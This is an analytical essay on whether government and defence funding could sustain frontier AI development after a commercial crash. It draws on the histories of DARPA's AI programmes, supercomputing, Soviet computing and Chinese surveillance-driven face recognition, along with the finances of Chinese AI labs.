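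To keep frontier AI progressing, a state would have to keep ordering new models while the current ones still worked well. That is easier to justify if the aim is to stay ahead of China than if it is to reach a milestone first, such as an AI system that can do most office work. A government pursuing a milestone might spend heavily for a few years and then start cutting back before reaching it, as NASA did in 1968.

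### Are the remembered cases typical?

Counting the famous successes and failures can't give the odds that state funding would work for AI, because many other projects were forgotten or kept secret. People remember Apollo because it succeeded and Concorde because it lost so much money, but they have mostly forgotten the dozens of ordinary projects that governments started and dropped. In August 1957, the Air Force lost a major fighter project and a pilotless Mach 3 bomber, and few people outside aviation could name either. The US government kept its Corona spy satellites secret until 1995, so a historian writing in 1990 would have missed one of the best examples of state-funded progress.

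Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, argues that the sample is also biased towards the post-war United States. Advocates of ambitious state projects often take it as their model, but it had an industrial lead that no country has today. Britain tried similar projects and did badly. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that Concorde and a British design of nuclear reactor had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, at least twelve times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year. He blamed this partly on state engineers who favoured the projects and controlled the advice ministers received. Kelsey finds from government records that Henderson was largely right about the engineers.

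Henderson's warning applies more to Europe than to the US. The leading AI labs are American, so the US government would be trying to sustain a lead, whereas post-war Britain was trying to leap ahead of a much richer rival. But a US government department could still make the same mistake if it had to rely on the labs' own experts to judge the labs' progress.

Comparing one programme before and after a change avoids some of this bias. The Pentagon bought launches from a protected supplier for years, then opened them to competition while launching the same kinds of satellites. Iridium had the same satellites and about the same number of customers before and after its debts disappeared. People still chose which cases to study, but these comparisons help show which change made the difference.

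### Was the source of money really the problem?

Physics explains much of the stagnation in aircraft speed. Above the speed of sound, shock waves carry away energy and increase drag. At the SR-71's speed, air heated its skin to over 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed had to learn to build with titanium. Supersonic flight uses roughly five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight, and passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% of a Boeing 747's. Private investment did no better than public funding at raising speeds, and airliners still fly at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958.

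Faster aircraft were still physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 research plane reached Mach 6.7. In 1956 two government researchers showed that a plane could use its own shock waves for extra lift, which made a Mach 3 bomber practical just before the White House decided it didn't want one. Engineers could have kept raising the speed record at a growing cost, but the buyers no longer thought it was worth the money. Something similar happened with Apollo, when NASA had working rockets but no further goal that Congress would fund on that scale.

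Launch is harder to explain this way. The physical limits on rockets were the same in 2005 as in 2017, and the Pentagon had not got the cheap rockets it wanted in 1995. It put reliability ahead of cost for some years after 2005, but by 2010 its officials were worried about costs again. The way the government spent its money probably did slow progress in launch, although SpaceX's engineers might also have succeeded under the old contracts if they could have won any.

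For AI, the result would therefore depend on why private money had run short. If investors left because larger models had stopped getting much better, a government would also get little improvement for each extra dollar, and might settle for the models it already had. If a lab's models were still improving quickly, but it failed because it had promised to buy more computing power than its sales could cover, public money for development could buy progress.

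## What happened when AI and supercomputing lived on defence money?

Computing is a closer precedent for frontier AI than jets or rockets, because defence money has supported AI before. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the Pentagon provided most of the funding for American AI research, when few companies could sell the results. Researchers made progress, but their budgets rose and fell with wars, deficits and changes of management. Their work also depended on faster computers, and commercial customers paid for most of the improvements in computer speed.

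### Open-ended grants in the 1960s

Private funders supported AI at the start but later pulled back. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. Researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped plan it. But around 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI, and the company became less interested.

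The Air Force and Navy were already paying for a few small groups. Funding grew in 1962, when the Pentagon's agency for risky research, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), opened a computing office. Its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, thought AI would eventually help commanders control their forces. He concentrated the money on a few centres and mostly let researchers choose their own problems. At MIT, a project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, later wrote that nothing like this had been in "our wildest imaginings".

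ARPA's AI funding was strategic demand with little pressure for quick results. Nobody there needed a particular AI system by a particular date, and the office was small and obscure enough to avoid much scrutiny.

### The downturn of the 1970s

This patient funding ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

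George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked every project how it would measure success and what its milestones were. He thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to 42% in fiscal year 1980. The office's total budget stagnated under Heilmeier, and DARPA's overall inflation-adjusted funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

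Historians differ on how badly this hurt AI. Roland and Shiman describe cuts to basic AI research and a community in turmoil. The National Research Council finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts can be right, because a laboratory can lose freedom in its research even if its grant continues. Robotics did lose funding, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for the British government's science funders in 1973 and an American panel raised similar doubts.

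Speech recognition shows how work could survive when DARPA withdrew. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. Its computing director wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers and a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. However, nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests. Some managers concluded that the work had failed, and DARPA cancelled the five-year follow-up program.

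IBM and other companies kept working on speech recognition. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975, where their program took about an hour to decode a sentence. They moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which soon quit the business, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984 and gave Dragon a contract in 1986. Late in 1993, the Bakers realised that ordinary desktop computers would soon be fast enough to let people dictate without pausing between words. They then started work on a program to do this, which Dragon released in 1997.

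In this case, private money sustained a technology through a gap in defence funding, whereas people now imagine defence money sustaining AI through a gap in private funding. It took several companies, and the research was cheap enough for a start-up to continue through custom projects and simpler products. A start-up could not sustain a frontier AI lab this way, because the lab would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

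### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

DARPA's next big push, the Strategic Computing programme, tried to build intelligent machines on a schedule. The plan was to develop better chips, faster computers and AI software in parallel, then combine them. The programme cost about $1 billion over a decade, although secret funds also passed in and out of its budget.

The two officials who designed DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative disagreed about how progress happens. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to support promising research and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would fund only something it could picture. The plan therefore promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build advanced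 computers, helped win support for the plan.

Strategic Computing received less money than planned from the start. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on it in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. It spent $68.2 million in 1985, had $104 million available in 1986 after Congress set aside $12 million for a computing centre in Syracuse, and allocated $102.3 million in 1987. Funding peaked at $132 million in 1988 and was below $100 million by 1990. In 1985 DARPA had handed some chip research to President Reagan's missile defence programme. A law to reduce the federal deficit then forced further cuts, which fell harder on everything else because Reagan protected missile defence. DARPA's leaders also favoured other projects. In 1987 they spent $100 million on a plane meant to fly at the edge of space, nearly as much as on all of Strategic Computing.

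The cuts damaged the plan because its parts depended on each other. Carnegie Mellon bought one self-driving vehicle instead of five. Teams working on the Army vehicle and on battle management never got some of the parallel computers they were counting on. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had turned their ideas into a single plan, all left within months of one another in 1985.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI needed new ideas more than money. He compared the existing approach to trying to row to the Moon, which would fail however many rowers the agency hired. In two years the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million.

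Private investors were losing confidence at about the same time. Strategic Computing had attracted a lot of venture capital into expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and into the costly computers built to run them in the programming language LISP. According to the National Research Council, the LISP machine business collapsed when general-purpose workstations caught up, and doubts grew about expert systems. DARPA could have stepped in as the buyer of last resort, but Schwartz had seen the same weaknesses as the investors and cut spending on expert systems.

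Some of the work succeeded. By late 1989 a Carnegie Mellon speech program called Sphinx could recognise a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as the person talked. A system for monitoring the readiness of Pacific Fleet ships did in ninety minutes what took staff about fifteen hours. But researchers could not make computers interpret camera images reliably enough for the Army's vehicle, and DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme made progress where the technology allowed. Speech and planning improved, but generous promises did not advance computer vision.

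Secrecy hindered one project that might otherwise have had very good feedback. Carnegie Mellon researchers were writing an expert system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, but much of the information it used was classified and they had no security clearances. Twice a year they sent the Navy a new version. The Navy added the real data, then removed it before sending the system back, so the researchers had to guess what data their program had used. Many employees at a frontier lab would face similar obstacles if the military became its main customer.

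DARPA shifted from Strategic Computing towards fast computers for scientific problems such as weather prediction, but nobody formally declared the programme over, and funding continued under the old budget heading. Congress's auditors noticed in 1993, after the change was complete, and Congress never demanded an accounting.

Adjusted for inflation, the whole programme cost roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in three or four weeks in late 2026. Only part of the programme's money went to AI, including $19.8 million in 1986. Defence money could support a large share of the field because the field was tiny, and even then the funding was unsteady.

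### Did one logistics program repay everything?

Supporters of defence-funded AI often cite DART, a program that helped the military decide which ships and aircraft should carry which loads and by what route. With it, planners could do in hours what had taken days or weeks by hand. In 1990 the US used DART to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, before the war with Iraq.

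Claims about DART's value vary widely. Roland and Shiman report a view that it justified all the AI spending of the Strategic Computing years. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), from the professional society AAAI, attributes to the agency's then director, Vic Reis, the claim that DART justified ARPA's entire investment in AI. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) gives the largest claim, citing a Commerce Department report that DART paid back everything the US government had spent on AI research in thirty years. None of these sources gives a calculation.

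A rough calculation makes the largest claim hard to believe. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* reports that a typical airlift mission to the Gulf cost $280,000 and that the US had flown more than 25,000 of them by August 1991. That comes to about $7 billion. The National Research Council puts federal spending on AI from 1984 to 1988, excluding Strategic Computing, at $611 million. To repay just those five years of spending, DART would have had to save almost 9% of the airlift's cost. But the Air Force scheduled the airlift with a different program, ADANS, which it developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

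DART also planned sea transport, so some savings could have come from there. By Tate's account, the research programme behind DART was due to receive $66 million between 1989 and 1998. DART could much more easily have repaid that sum, which is under 1% of the airlift's cost. Reis may also have meant that getting troops into position sooner was worth more than any saving. That is a reasonable military judgement, but it isn't evidence that thirty years of research made a profit.

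### Supercomputers came to run on other people's chips

Weapons laboratories and codebreaking agencies were the most dependable buyers of the fastest computers because they had enormous calculations to do and could pay high prices. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of its day, in 1976. If strategic demand alone could sustain any part of computing, it should have been able to sustain supercomputing.

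But the government was becoming a minor customer for computers in general. According to Roland and Shiman, it had more than half of the computers in use in the US during the 1950s, 20% in 1960, 10% in 1965 and 5% in 1975. Its share of national spending on computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15% by 1979. The government had helped to create the computer industry, but the industry then grew faster than government demand, as had happened with integrated circuits in the 1960s.

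Supercomputer makers depended on the memory-chip industry. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Japanese companies sold memory chips in the US below cost and nearly wiped out American production. Cray and its rival ETA came to rely on Japanese suppliers, and memory prices rose sharply when those suppliers cut output and the US government imposed tariffs. Weapons laboratories could afford to buy supercomputers but had little influence over the market for the parts.

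Commercial processors were also catching up with custom ones. Suppose that a custom processor is L times as fast as the best commercial one, and that commercial processors double in speed every d years. If the custom design stays the same, its lead lasts:

t = d × log₂(L)

A tenfold lead over ordinary processors disappears in five years if their performance doubles every eighteen months. A specialised company can stay ahead by releasing better designs, but it has to recover the cost of each from perhaps a few dozen sales, while a maker of ordinary processors can spread the same cost over millions.

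DARPA tried to get around the limits of single fast processors by combining many cheaper ones. Thinking Machines was one of the main beneficiaries, and its Connection Machine had up to about 65,000 simple processors. DARPA placed at least sixteen of the second model with organisations in two and a half years, although the Navy and the missile defence office paid for some of them. The company claimed a world speed record in 1991 and went bankrupt in 1994. Some people cited the bankruptcy as a danger of defence support, arguing that DARPA's orders had shielded the company from the market for too long. But Roland and Shiman point out that computers of this kind were extremely hard to program for most purposes, which would have limited sales whoever the first customers were.

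Intel, which took DARPA money for a similar project, had much less to lose. It built its parallel computers around a processor it already sold, and it would still have had its personal computer business if government orders stopped. Seymour Cray, the designer of the Cray-1, instead used gallium arsenide in his last major project. DARPA had backed research on the material because it was expected to make chips faster and more resistant to radiation than silicon. Cray's company went bankrupt in 1995. Silicon had far more customers, so manufacturers kept improving it.

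The weapons laboratories adapted by building on processors developed for mass markets. After nuclear testing ended in 1992, the Energy Department needed much more powerful computers to simulate ageing warheads. The first big machine in its new programme, at Sandia National Laboratories, passed a trillion calculations a second in 1996 using thousands of Intel Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for ordinary servers and workstations. In 2008, a Los Alamos machine using a version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 became the first to pass a thousand trillion. The planned Argonne computer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips also relies on a mass market, in this case commercial AI.

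State demand continued to produce much faster supercomputers after the specialised makers failed. The government paid for the difficult work of connecting, programming and housing the processors, but customers outside defence had covered much of the cost of improving the processors themselves. The faster machines are therefore weak evidence that a state could have achieved the same gains alone.

### Soviet computing without a consumer market

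The Soviet Union is a closer test of that, because the state controlled both production and demand. Its armed forces wanted good computers and its engineers could design them. In March 1961 an experimental defence system controlled by the Soviet-designed M-40 computer destroyed a ballistic missile warhead in flight. The BESM-6, a fast scientific computer introduced later in the decade, was respectable by world standards. Soviet factories kept making it until the late 1980s, a sign of how slowly they produced a replacement.

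At the end of the 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to base a new family of general-purpose computers on IBM's System/360 instead of a domestic design. Compatible machines could run the huge stock of software written for IBM's. But the first models arrived in the early 1970s, about seven years after the originals, and IBM had already introduced newer machines. Soviet engineers had to work out how to manufacture each design with worse components, so copying saved them less effort than it might seem.

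Soviet factories never had millions of households and small businesses buying their chips, so they missed the practice and revenue that US and Japanese manufacturers got from large orders. Soviet customers could not easily switch suppliers when a computer was unreliable. Western export controls, secrecy between ministries and a planning system that rewarded factories for output more than quality also held the industry back, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap with the US and Japan came from the missing consumer market.

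Military orders preserved the Soviet Union's ability to design original computers. Its engineers built the Elbrus series for missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of the ideas in it were advanced for their time. But military demand did not provide a supply of cheap, reliable chips good enough to keep up with the West.

Copying IBM was possible only because IBM's commercial customers paid for each new generation of computers. A middle power today could similarly follow the American or Chinese frontier at a distance. If commercial AI collapsed everywhere, a state that wanted progress would have no products from a richer market to copy.

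### Would AI chips keep improving?

Like the weapons laboratories, a government that replaced private funding for frontier AI would depend on commercial chips. The budgets worked out earlier rely on AI chips continuing to become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If a crash slowed that to 15%, the same yearly budget would buy twice as much computing after five years as it does now, instead of 3.7 times as much at the current rate.

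Some of the progress would continue anyway, because companies make AI chips with much the same methods as processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and those customers would still be there. Nvidia began as a maker of graphics chips for games, and until about 2022 it earned more from gamers than from data centres. Researchers had found that the same chips were good at training neural networks, so AI benefited for years from improvements that gamers paid for.

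Other parts have few customers outside AI. Today's best AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, methods for joining several pieces of silicon in one package, and equipment that links tens of thousands of processors. Phones and games consoles need little of this. If AI orders stopped, manufacturers would probably stop expanding these lines long before they stopped improving phone chips.

The price of each chip would also depend on how many the maker could sell. If a new generation costs F to develop and each chip costs m to manufacture, then selling N chips requires an average price of at least:

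m + F/N

In an invented but plausible example, a generation of chips costs $10 billion to develop and each chip costs $6,000 to make. The break-even price is $8,000 with 5 million sales and $26,000 with 500,000. Rather than charge $26,000, a maker might release new designs less often, which would keep the price down but slow improvement.

However, a government programme on the scale of Apollo would itself be a mass market. With the 80% hardware share from Berg and Ho's estimate, an annual budget of $244 billion would include about $195 billion for hardware. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2025 were only $115 billion, and that was enough to support very rapid chip development. The analogy with 1990s supercomputers therefore doesn't hold, because their makers failed in a market far too small to pay for competitive processors, whereas a state serious about continuing the AI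 race would order more hardware than the whole world did a few years ago.

Even a programme that paid only for one lab's development, at $24–29 billion a year, would spend more than Nvidia earned from data-centre sales in the year to January 2023. Those sales were about $15 billion as the boom was starting, and Nvidia's AI chips were already improving quickly. But gamers were helping to pay for that progress, and chip factories have become more expensive since. With a programme of this size, chips would therefore probably improve more slowly unless commercial demand for AI stayed fairly strong. It might well stay strong, since the labs would still need chips to serve their existing customers.

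Chip makers would also have to believe that the orders would last. They choose designs and build factories years before they can sell the chips, so one bad budget year could deter them. Strategic Computing received 28% less than planned in 1985, and less than planned in each of the next three years. To get as much investment from manufacturers as private demand does now, a government would probably have to sign multi-year purchase contracts with heavy cancellation penalties.

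## Do surveillance demand and state money carry AI in China?

China seems a weaker example of AI advancing without commercial returns than it first looks. Private money appears to have paid for most of its progress in general-purpose models, and much of that progress has depended on following the United States. The country's specialist labs do earn little by American standards, yet they have built the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Communist Party also treats AI as a national priority and wants it for surveillance, and police contracts have helped Chinese face-recognition companies develop more products.

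### From unrest to software

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used three sets of records from China to test whether a government's demand for control can lead to innovation. The economists found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in news reports. A finance ministry database held nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between security agencies and face-recognition companies. Chinese companies also have to register new software with the government, so the economists could count the products of 7,837 face-recognition companies.

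They first examined police purchases, comparing each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time and adjusting for national trends and for local income, population and tax revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Unrest therefore explains some of the purchases, but the police were buying a lot anyway.

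Something else, such as rapid growth in a city, might cause both unrest and police spending. The economists therefore predicted local unrest from 18 local weather measures and whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Purchases responded even more strongly to this predicted unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, so it probably wasn't affecting police budgets in some other way.

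The technology also seems to have worked. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more face recognition, and about half as much where they had also bought more cameras. Face recognition in schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference. Police departments that bought the technology later hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. A police force that sees such results has a reason to keep buying the technology, as the buyers of spy satellites did.

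The effect on the companies matters more for AI progress. Beraja and colleagues followed companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. These companies had shown no unusual growth before the contract. Over the next two years, they released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the extra products were for commercial customers. After the contract, they were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Rivals without contracts did no worse, although the economists could not check whether the boom drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

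A government contract brings money and connections whichever agency signs it. To isolate the effect of police work, the economists compared these companies with others that won contracts from schools, hospitals and similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contracts still led to almost 10 more products. When the economists adjusted for the company's size and the contract's value, the estimate fell to four and was too imprecise to rule out zero. Using unrest predicted from the weather, it was also about four, but statistically significant. They argue that adjusting for size and value goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it also means some of the benefit probably came from the money and would have followed any large order.

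### Why police footage was so useful

Three of the same economists had already studied what companies get from the police besides money. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, think that data is a large part of it. In a slightly simplified form, their model of a company is:

commercial products = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

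government products = G(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

An engineer who works on a police system can't work on a commercial one at the same time, so a police contract might reduce commercial output. But government data can help a company build both kinds of product. A company that has trained a program to match faces in police footage can adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. The contract helps commercial innovation if the gain from reusing data is greater than the loss from diverting staff.

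The economists tested this by comparing police contracts. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local government had already bought an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person, and "data-scarce" otherwise. One police department in Heilongjiang wanted a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. All police contracts bring money and status, so a difference in output between companies with data-rich and data-scarce contracts is more likely to come from the footage. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products (an increase of 20.2%) and 2.9 more government products than companies with data-scarce ones.

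However, even companies with data-scarce contracts released 5.8 more commercial products over those three years. At face value, the extra footage accounts for only about a quarter of the total increase after a data-rich contract. This estimate is rough, because data-scarce contracts still bring some data and better companies may be more likely to win police contracts.

One of the paper's arguments against this kind of selection is weak. According to a footnote, companies with data-rich contracts had less capital than the others, but in the summary table they had more, an average of $35.3 million against $19.9 million. The two groups' output had not been diverging before they won the contracts, which is stronger evidence against selection.

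Both studies count products, which is a weak measure of quality. Beraja, Kao and colleagues describe most of the new software as small inventions. They also have some evidence of quality, since Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of face-recognition accuracy. So a state that wanted control did help support an industry at the technological frontier.

The same mechanism would do much less for general-purpose models. Street cameras and identity records give the police data that no private company can collect. Language models learn mostly from text and code, and labs can get most of that without a police contract. Face recognition was also cheap to develop. The companies with government contracts had average capital of $22.8 million, enough to cover Anthropic's recent compute bill for about five hours, so a few police orders could make a difference to them. The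 contract records also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The economists do not claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation.

### SenseTime after the surveillance boom

SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed company known for face recognition, shows what can happen when surveillance orders fall. In the first half of 2023, revenue from its "smart city" business, which sold systems to city governments, fell by 57.7% to 183.8 million yuan (about $26 million), according to The Standard's *SenseTime loss edges down by 1pc*. That business's share of company revenue fell from about 31% a year earlier to 13%. SenseTime had lost 46.8 billion yuan since 2018, more than thirty times its total revenue for that half-year.

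The company was changing its focus, but its city customers were also short of money. Chinese local governments had relied heavily on selling land to developers, and that income fell by more than two-fifths between 2021 and 2024 after the property market slumped. Police and city officials may have wanted surveillance as much as ever, but they had less to spend on it.

Many of SenseTime's customers have also been slow to pay. By June 2026 they owed it about 7 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue for the half-year. According to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, 3.26 billion yuan of this was more than three years old. Those debts date from before mid-2023, when cities made up more of SenseTime's sales, so local governments probably owe much of that money. Some old debts do get paid. SenseTime (2025) reported collecting a record 3.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than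 the 2.4 billion yuan of revenue it booked in that period.

SenseTime grew again by selling generative AI, which made up 60.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2024, according to The Standard's *SenseTime still in the red by 24b yuan*. A year later, sales of computer vision, which includes face recognition, were still shrinking, down 14.8% according to Caixin Global (2025). By the first half of 2026, computer vision was growing again but brought in only 17% of revenue, while generative AI brought in 79.9%, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

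The company also reported its first profit since going public, 617 million yuan, but this came from gains in the value of its stakes in other companies. On its adjusted measure, it lost 386 million yuan. Sales have kept accelerating, and SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 30.4%, which implies growth of about 60% in the third quarter.

SenseTime is only one company, American sanctions also hurt it, and some of its generative AI customers may be state bodies. Still, China's cities cut their orders from it when their income fell, whereas the Pentagon paid more for its rockets when commercial customers failed to appear. Much of China's demand for surveillance comes from local police forces, whose budgets depend on the local economy, and a crash in AI could easily coincide with a wider slump.

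### Security agencies can use open models for free

Chinese officials adopted language models quickly once good domestic ones were available. In February 2025, district governments in Shenzhen began using models from DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, for paperwork. The same month, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology.

This kind of demand may bring DeepSeek almost no revenue. Anyone can download its models, so a police force or an army unit can run one on its own computers without paying DeepSeek. The force or unit might pay a contractor to install the model and a chip maker for the hardware. Most of the money would then go to companies that adapt and run existing models, as it does with many of the Pentagon's contracts.

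DeepSeek would not get the data either. Face-recognition companies improved their products by working with police footage, but a security agency that downloads a model can keep its files on its own network and has good reason to. Strategic demand for Chinese models could therefore become very large without bringing their developers the money or data that helped the face-recognition companies.

The state could still pay labs directly to build secret models, and China publishes too little about its military and intelligence spending for outsiders to rule that out. But the leading labs have strong private reasons to build good models anyway, so their progress is not evidence of secret funding.

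### How much does the state put in?

The largest national funds support chips. The government set up a third national chip fund in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and a national AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Registered capital is the amount a fund's shareholders have promised to pay in, usually over several years, so these totals are more like the ceiling on an American contract than money spent. The chip fund also pays for factories and equipment that serve phones, cars and many other uses besides AI.

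At the end of 2025 the government unveiled three more funds, which should put more than $7 billion into young companies, according to Asia Tech Review's *China's top AI startups aren't making much money at all*. The funds cover quantum technology, biomedicine and aerospace as well as chips, and invest only in companies worth less than $71 million, which rules out every leading Chinese lab. Funds like these may help produce a future DeepSeek, but they can't pay for the leading labs' next models.

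State investors have sometimes backed a leading lab directly. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put roughly 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing lab now known as Z.ai. That was more than twice what the lab earned in all of 2025, so public money helped sustain it. But the cities bought shares, hoping both to profit and to attract AI businesses. The investment was partly a bet on commercial returns, and cities with strained budgets might not repeat it after a crash.

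Local governments also help in ways that are harder to add up. Some give companies vouchers for computing time, and several provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips, which tend to need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. These discounts are small compared with the cost of computing capacity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about $700 million of electricity. Halving the price would save $350 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $45 billion that each gigawatt cost in Anthropic's deal for Google's chips.

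Private companies have promised at least as much. In February 2025, the online shopping company Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is over six times the capital of the national AI fund and more than the latest chip fund. Alibaba can draw on profits from shopping and cloud computing, much as Google draws on advertising. Its spending isn't free of state influence, since it can still benefit from cheap land, power and bank loans, but it has its own commercial reasons to build data centres.

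### Progress with little revenue

Every specialist Chinese lab had less than $1 billion of annualized revenue as of late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye's count of AI companies' sales, when OpenAI and Anthropic were earning tens of billions. Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. On the face of it, China has mostly kept pace despite earning far less revenue.

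Part of the answer is that Chinese AI labs have started to earn revenue. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, reportedly earned more in February 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026). By August, the Shanghai lab MiniMax had annualized revenue of $800 million, Caixin reported. These labs still earn far less than their American rivals, but they seem to be moving towards a similar commercial model.

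The count of specialist labs also leaves out some of the biggest sources of private money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent develop models with profits from shopping, advertising and games. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. ForkLog's *Chinese AI Startups Trail American Rivals in Revenue* describes a ranking that also excluded Alibaba and Tencent, in which apps from four private Chinese companies earned 1.23% of the top hundred AI apps' revenue.

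Investors have been even more willing to wait for profits in China than in the United States. Z.ai had $106 million of revenue in 2025. At times in 2026 the stock market valued it at more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), according to Fortune (2026), or about 1,200 times that revenue. At that price, Z.ai could have raised about twelve times its 2025 revenue by selling new shares worth just 1% of the company. Investors expected much more revenue later, and that expectation would disappear in a crash.

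State funding also doesn't correlate very closely with success. DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund, took an early lead in China. Z.ai, which has city investors, drew the most attention in June 2026 with a strong coding model. Weeks later Moonshot, which counts Alibaba among its main backers, released Kimi K3, and Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days. If state money were the main cause of progress, the labs with the most state money should have stayed ahead.

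### Following is cheaper than leading

Chinese labs also need less money because they are following the frontier labs. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, which puts the two Chinese labs' total below $700 million. Most of their money went to development, but Anthropic still spent at least six times as much on development as the two combined.

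Waiting explains some of the gap. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year, and chips give 30% more computing per dollar. If a leader pays C to reach that level, a lab that arrives m months later pays:

C ÷ (3 × 1.3)^(m/12)

A follower pays about 45% as much as the leader with a seven-month delay, and about 20% with a fourteen-month delay. The first figure of three is only a plausible round number, but on these assumptions the average delay reduces the cost by a factor of a little over two, well short of six.

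Followers save more because they can learn from other labs' results. American labs publish some of their research, and even a new product shows that an ability is possible, so followers run fewer failed experiments. Chinese labs can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can pass on some of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the original cost. It is hard to know how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because labs have little reason to admit it and several American companies forbid it.

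Chinese researchers have also contributed important methods of their own. They work for less money than Americans, and an average AI engineer earns about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, according to another Fortune article (2026), which also reports that China trains one and a half to two times as many PhDs in fields relevant to AI as the United States. Skilled staff at these wages would still be available after a crash. The savings are small next to an American lab's compute bill, but they matter a lot to labs that spend only a few hundred million dollars a year on compute.

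China has also drawn partly on the American boom for its chips. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six leading Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia but were exploring Chinese chips. American export controls limit what they can buy, but the Nvidia chips they do have are cheap and powerful partly because customers elsewhere paid for the chips' development.

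### Would China withstand a crash better?

Some people expect China to do better than the United States if the AI boom ends badly, and the low cost of Chinese labs is a good reason to think so. At 2025 spending levels, the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan could pay for MiniMax's and Zhipu's compute for about twelve years. If their compute costs doubled every year, the money would run out in the fourth year. Their costs have probably risen a lot since 2025, and the fund has other companies to support. Even so, Beijing could keep several of its best labs running for less than it would cost Washington to keep one of its own.

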